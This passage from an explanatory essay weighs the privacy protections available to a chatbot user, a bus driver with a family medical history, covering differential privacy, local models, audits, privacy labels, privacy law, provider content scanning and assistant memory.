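Differential privacy deals with the trained model. It requires that adding or removing any one record make little difference to the probability of any result. Formally, a training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record and any set of outcomes S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Engineers usually achieve differential privacy by capping how much each record can change the model at each training step and then adding random noise. A smaller ε means a stronger privacy guarantee, and δ is a tiny allowance for cases that break the bound set by ε.

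Google's VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model released in September 2025, has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about 1 in 9 billion. Since e² is about 7.4, an outcome with a 1-in-a-million chance without a particular record has at most about a 7.4-in-a-million chance with it. If that outcome would cost the driver $30,000, the extra 6.4-in-a-million chance from including her record adds at most about 19 cents to her expected loss.

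This puts an upper bound on m × e, the chance that the model retains something and somebody gets it out, which extraction tests can't do. It also covers harms nobody has thought of, as long as they come through the trained model, because the definition applies to every possible outcome. Few other precautions address unawareness.

For VaultGemma, a "record" is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person. If the driver's medical history appeared in five sequences, the guarantee for all five together would have an ε of 10. That would raise the factor from 7.4 to about 22,000, and a 1-in-a-million chance could rise to 2%. Google trained the model on web pages, code and similar text, but the same problem would arise with chats if someone pasted her history into each one. The guarantee also doesn't hide what her siblings write about their mother.

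Noise also makes models worse. Google reported that VaultGemma performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier, so the protection also lowers B. Users can't see the noise, and the formula bounds the risk only if the provider trained the model the way it says it did. An auditor would have to confirm this from the code and training records.

### Keeping the chat at home

A model that runs on the driver's own phone can answer her questions without sending them to the provider. She can test this by switching off the phone's connection and seeing whether the model still answers. The test doesn't rule out an app that saves her questions and uploads them later, but someone monitoring the phone's traffic could look for that.

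Running the model locally lowers the part of p that comes from servers, but it usually lowers B too, because large models don't fit on phones. Suppose a local answer is worth $45 to the driver and a cloud answer $60. With $30,000 at stake, the local answer is the better choice if using the cloud adds more than a 1-in-2,000 chance of the loss. Someone could still steal the phone, and its backups may be stored on a company's servers.

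She can also split the work by masking personal details on her own computer before she sends a prompt. Privacy Filter, a small model that OpenAI released in April 2026 and anyone can download, finds and masks such details in text. Using it would mainly lower L, though like all redaction it leaves clues that a capable reader could use.

### Audits and labels

An auditor can look where users can't. If one examined 3,000 randomly chosen chats from people who had opted out of training, and found that the provider had trained on none of them, the true rate would be below 0.1% with 95% confidence, since

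0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

This sets an upper limit on u, the chance that the provider trains on a chat, and the driver can benefit from it without access to her own record. The calculation assumes that the auditor saw complete records and chose the sample, and it applies only to the period the auditor examined.

NCC Group's review of Google's system shows why an audit's scope matters. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on it. They found, among other things, a timing weakness that might unmask users under particular conditions, but they considered it hard to exploit. The review, which Google commissioned, excluded the platform that runs the enclaves on AMD processors and the phone apps that send the data. This doesn't make the findings wrong, but "independently audited" may mean that nobody outside the company examined the part a user is worried about.

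An auditor may also be examining something other than data practices. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that four outside organizations would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems, which is different from checking whether a deleted chat is gone.

Privacy labels summarize data practices in a few lines, and their accuracy depends on who checks them. App developers fill in the labels in Apple's App Store themselves. In *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest* (2022), Koch and colleagues recorded the traffic from 1,687 iPhone apps and found that at least 276, or 16%, sent data their labels didn't declare. They opened the apps but didn't use them, so the true share was probably higher. Even a perfect traffic test couldn't show what happens to data on a chatbot provider's servers, where the label matters most.

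A privacy seal can mislead users if careless companies are more likely than careful ones to seek it. Benjamin Edelman found in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011) that websites certified by TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer of privacy seals, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones. Cecere, Le Guel and Omrani (2018), in *Why Does No One Read Website Privacy Policies*, suggest that similar adverse selection could leave only poor privacy policies in the market. In Erlei and colleagues' experiment, participants who paid for a label got a real guarantee, so their bids don't show what an unchecked label is worth.

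### Can users rely on experts?

The driver isn't going to inspect server software, just as she doesn't inspect her bus's brakes. A mechanic can test the brakes on the bus she drives, but an expert who examined a clean copy of an ordinary cloud service's software couldn't tell whether the driver was getting that same copy.

With Apple's design, a user's phone sends data only to servers running software listed in a public log. The provider therefore can't show researchers clean software and run an unlisted version for everyone else. This makes it reasonable for users to rely on researchers they don't know, provided that some researchers inspect the software, that they can publish what they find, and that the software on the user's phone checks the log properly.

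Whether they look is partly a lemons problem again, because each expert can assume that another has done the work. Apple pays for important findings, which helps. If ten researchers each had an independent 20% chance of spotting a hidden copying function, the chance that at least one would find it is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

They won't be fully independent if they all use the same tools from Apple and skip the same difficult component. Even so, 89% is much higher than the chance that a user will discover the function by reading the privacy policy.

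### Legal duties and penalties

Law changes the provider's calculation. A fine raises X in the condition g < d × X. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue for serious breaches. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum is $800 million, enough to deter a breach worth $50 million if the chance of detection were above about 6%. But regulators rarely impose the maximum, and they cannot fine a practice that nobody discovers. Inspection powers and protection for whistleblowers raise d, so they may deter more breaches than a larger fine would.

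Some laws make providers disclose more. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that release new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and the official template includes a question about whether they trained on users' interactions with their models. Under the act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to enforce this requirement in August 2026. Providers now take a greater risk if they answer falsely, but users still can't check whether the answer is true.

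California is moving towards verification more slowly. Rules that took effect in January 2026 require some businesses to undergo independent cybersecurity audits. The largest must file their first certifications by April 2028, so as of late 2026 the rules have not yet produced any evidence. Businesses will certify to the state that they completed the audit, but they don't have to publish it.

European and Californian law also give people the right to have their data deleted. Deletion shortens the time in which a chat could be stolen or become subject to new terms, which lowers p. But users can't check that a chat has been deleted, and deletion may not cover copies kept for a court or models already trained on the chat.

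Rules for the people who might use the information can help even if the provider can't be trusted. The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act bars employers and health insurers from using family medical history against someone, such as the multiple sclerosis of the driver's mother. This lowers h, the chance that a reader of the information harms her. She would notice being fired, unlike the secret copying of her chat, and could take it to court. The act doesn't cover life insurance, and it doesn't stop anyone from using her own blurred vision against her.

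### When the provider needs to read the data

A service that doesn't store requests is easy to reason about, but it can't detect patterns across them, which is why Anthropic stored business customers' prompts. Detecting such patterns conflicts with Apple's design, which removes the user's identity so that nobody can link a user's requests to each other.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both proposed compromises for business customers. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes Anthropic's, which lets customers keep the stored data in their own cloud accounts while automated systems scan it and send them warnings. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) previews OpenAI's, which scans content on the customer's infrastructure or under the customer's encryption keys and sends OpenAI only a limited signal about the type of activity. Under a legal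 exception, OpenAI keeps images that software flags as possible child sexual abuse for human review.

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* objects that "our employees can't see it" does not mean "our systems can't see it". Software has to unlock the data to scan it. When the article appeared, neither company had explained how this would work or published an independent audit of the design.

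Attestation could, in principle, narrow that gap. The scanner could run in an enclave, and outsiders could confirm that it outputs only a category and a severity level. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a conference talk by OpenAI engineer Tetali, argues that such tools can support safety checks without routine human access, and lists appeals and software updates among the unsolved problems. Publishing the scanner's code might also help attackers get around it.

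Appeals are a problem because scanners make mistakes. If a scanner wrongly flagged 1 chat in 10,000, someone with a thousand chats would have about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. A stranger may read the flagged chat if people review the flags. The user loses less privacy if only the chat's category is disclosed, but she may have to hand over the conversation to contest the flag.

The driver can't choose these business arrangements on her personal account. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a default minimum of 30 days' storage for its strongest models, including in its consumer apps. She may be able to use Incognito Chat, which Meta began rolling out on WhatsApp in May 2026. Reuters' *Meta to launch 'Incognito Chat' for private AI conversations on WhatsApp* (2026) reports that it hides conversations even from Meta. eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private*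 asks who can then scrutinize the AI. If the AI wrongly told her she was fit to drive, she might have no record of it, because the messages disappear by default.

Memory creates the same difficulty in a milder form. A chatbot that remembers her symptoms next month must store them somewhere. Her phone could store the memories and send the relevant ones with each question, so the server could still delete everything. That works less well for an assistant that acts while her phone is off. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents, each with its own computer, that work across the apps a user connects. Such an agent's task has no obvious end, when it could delete the data it holds.
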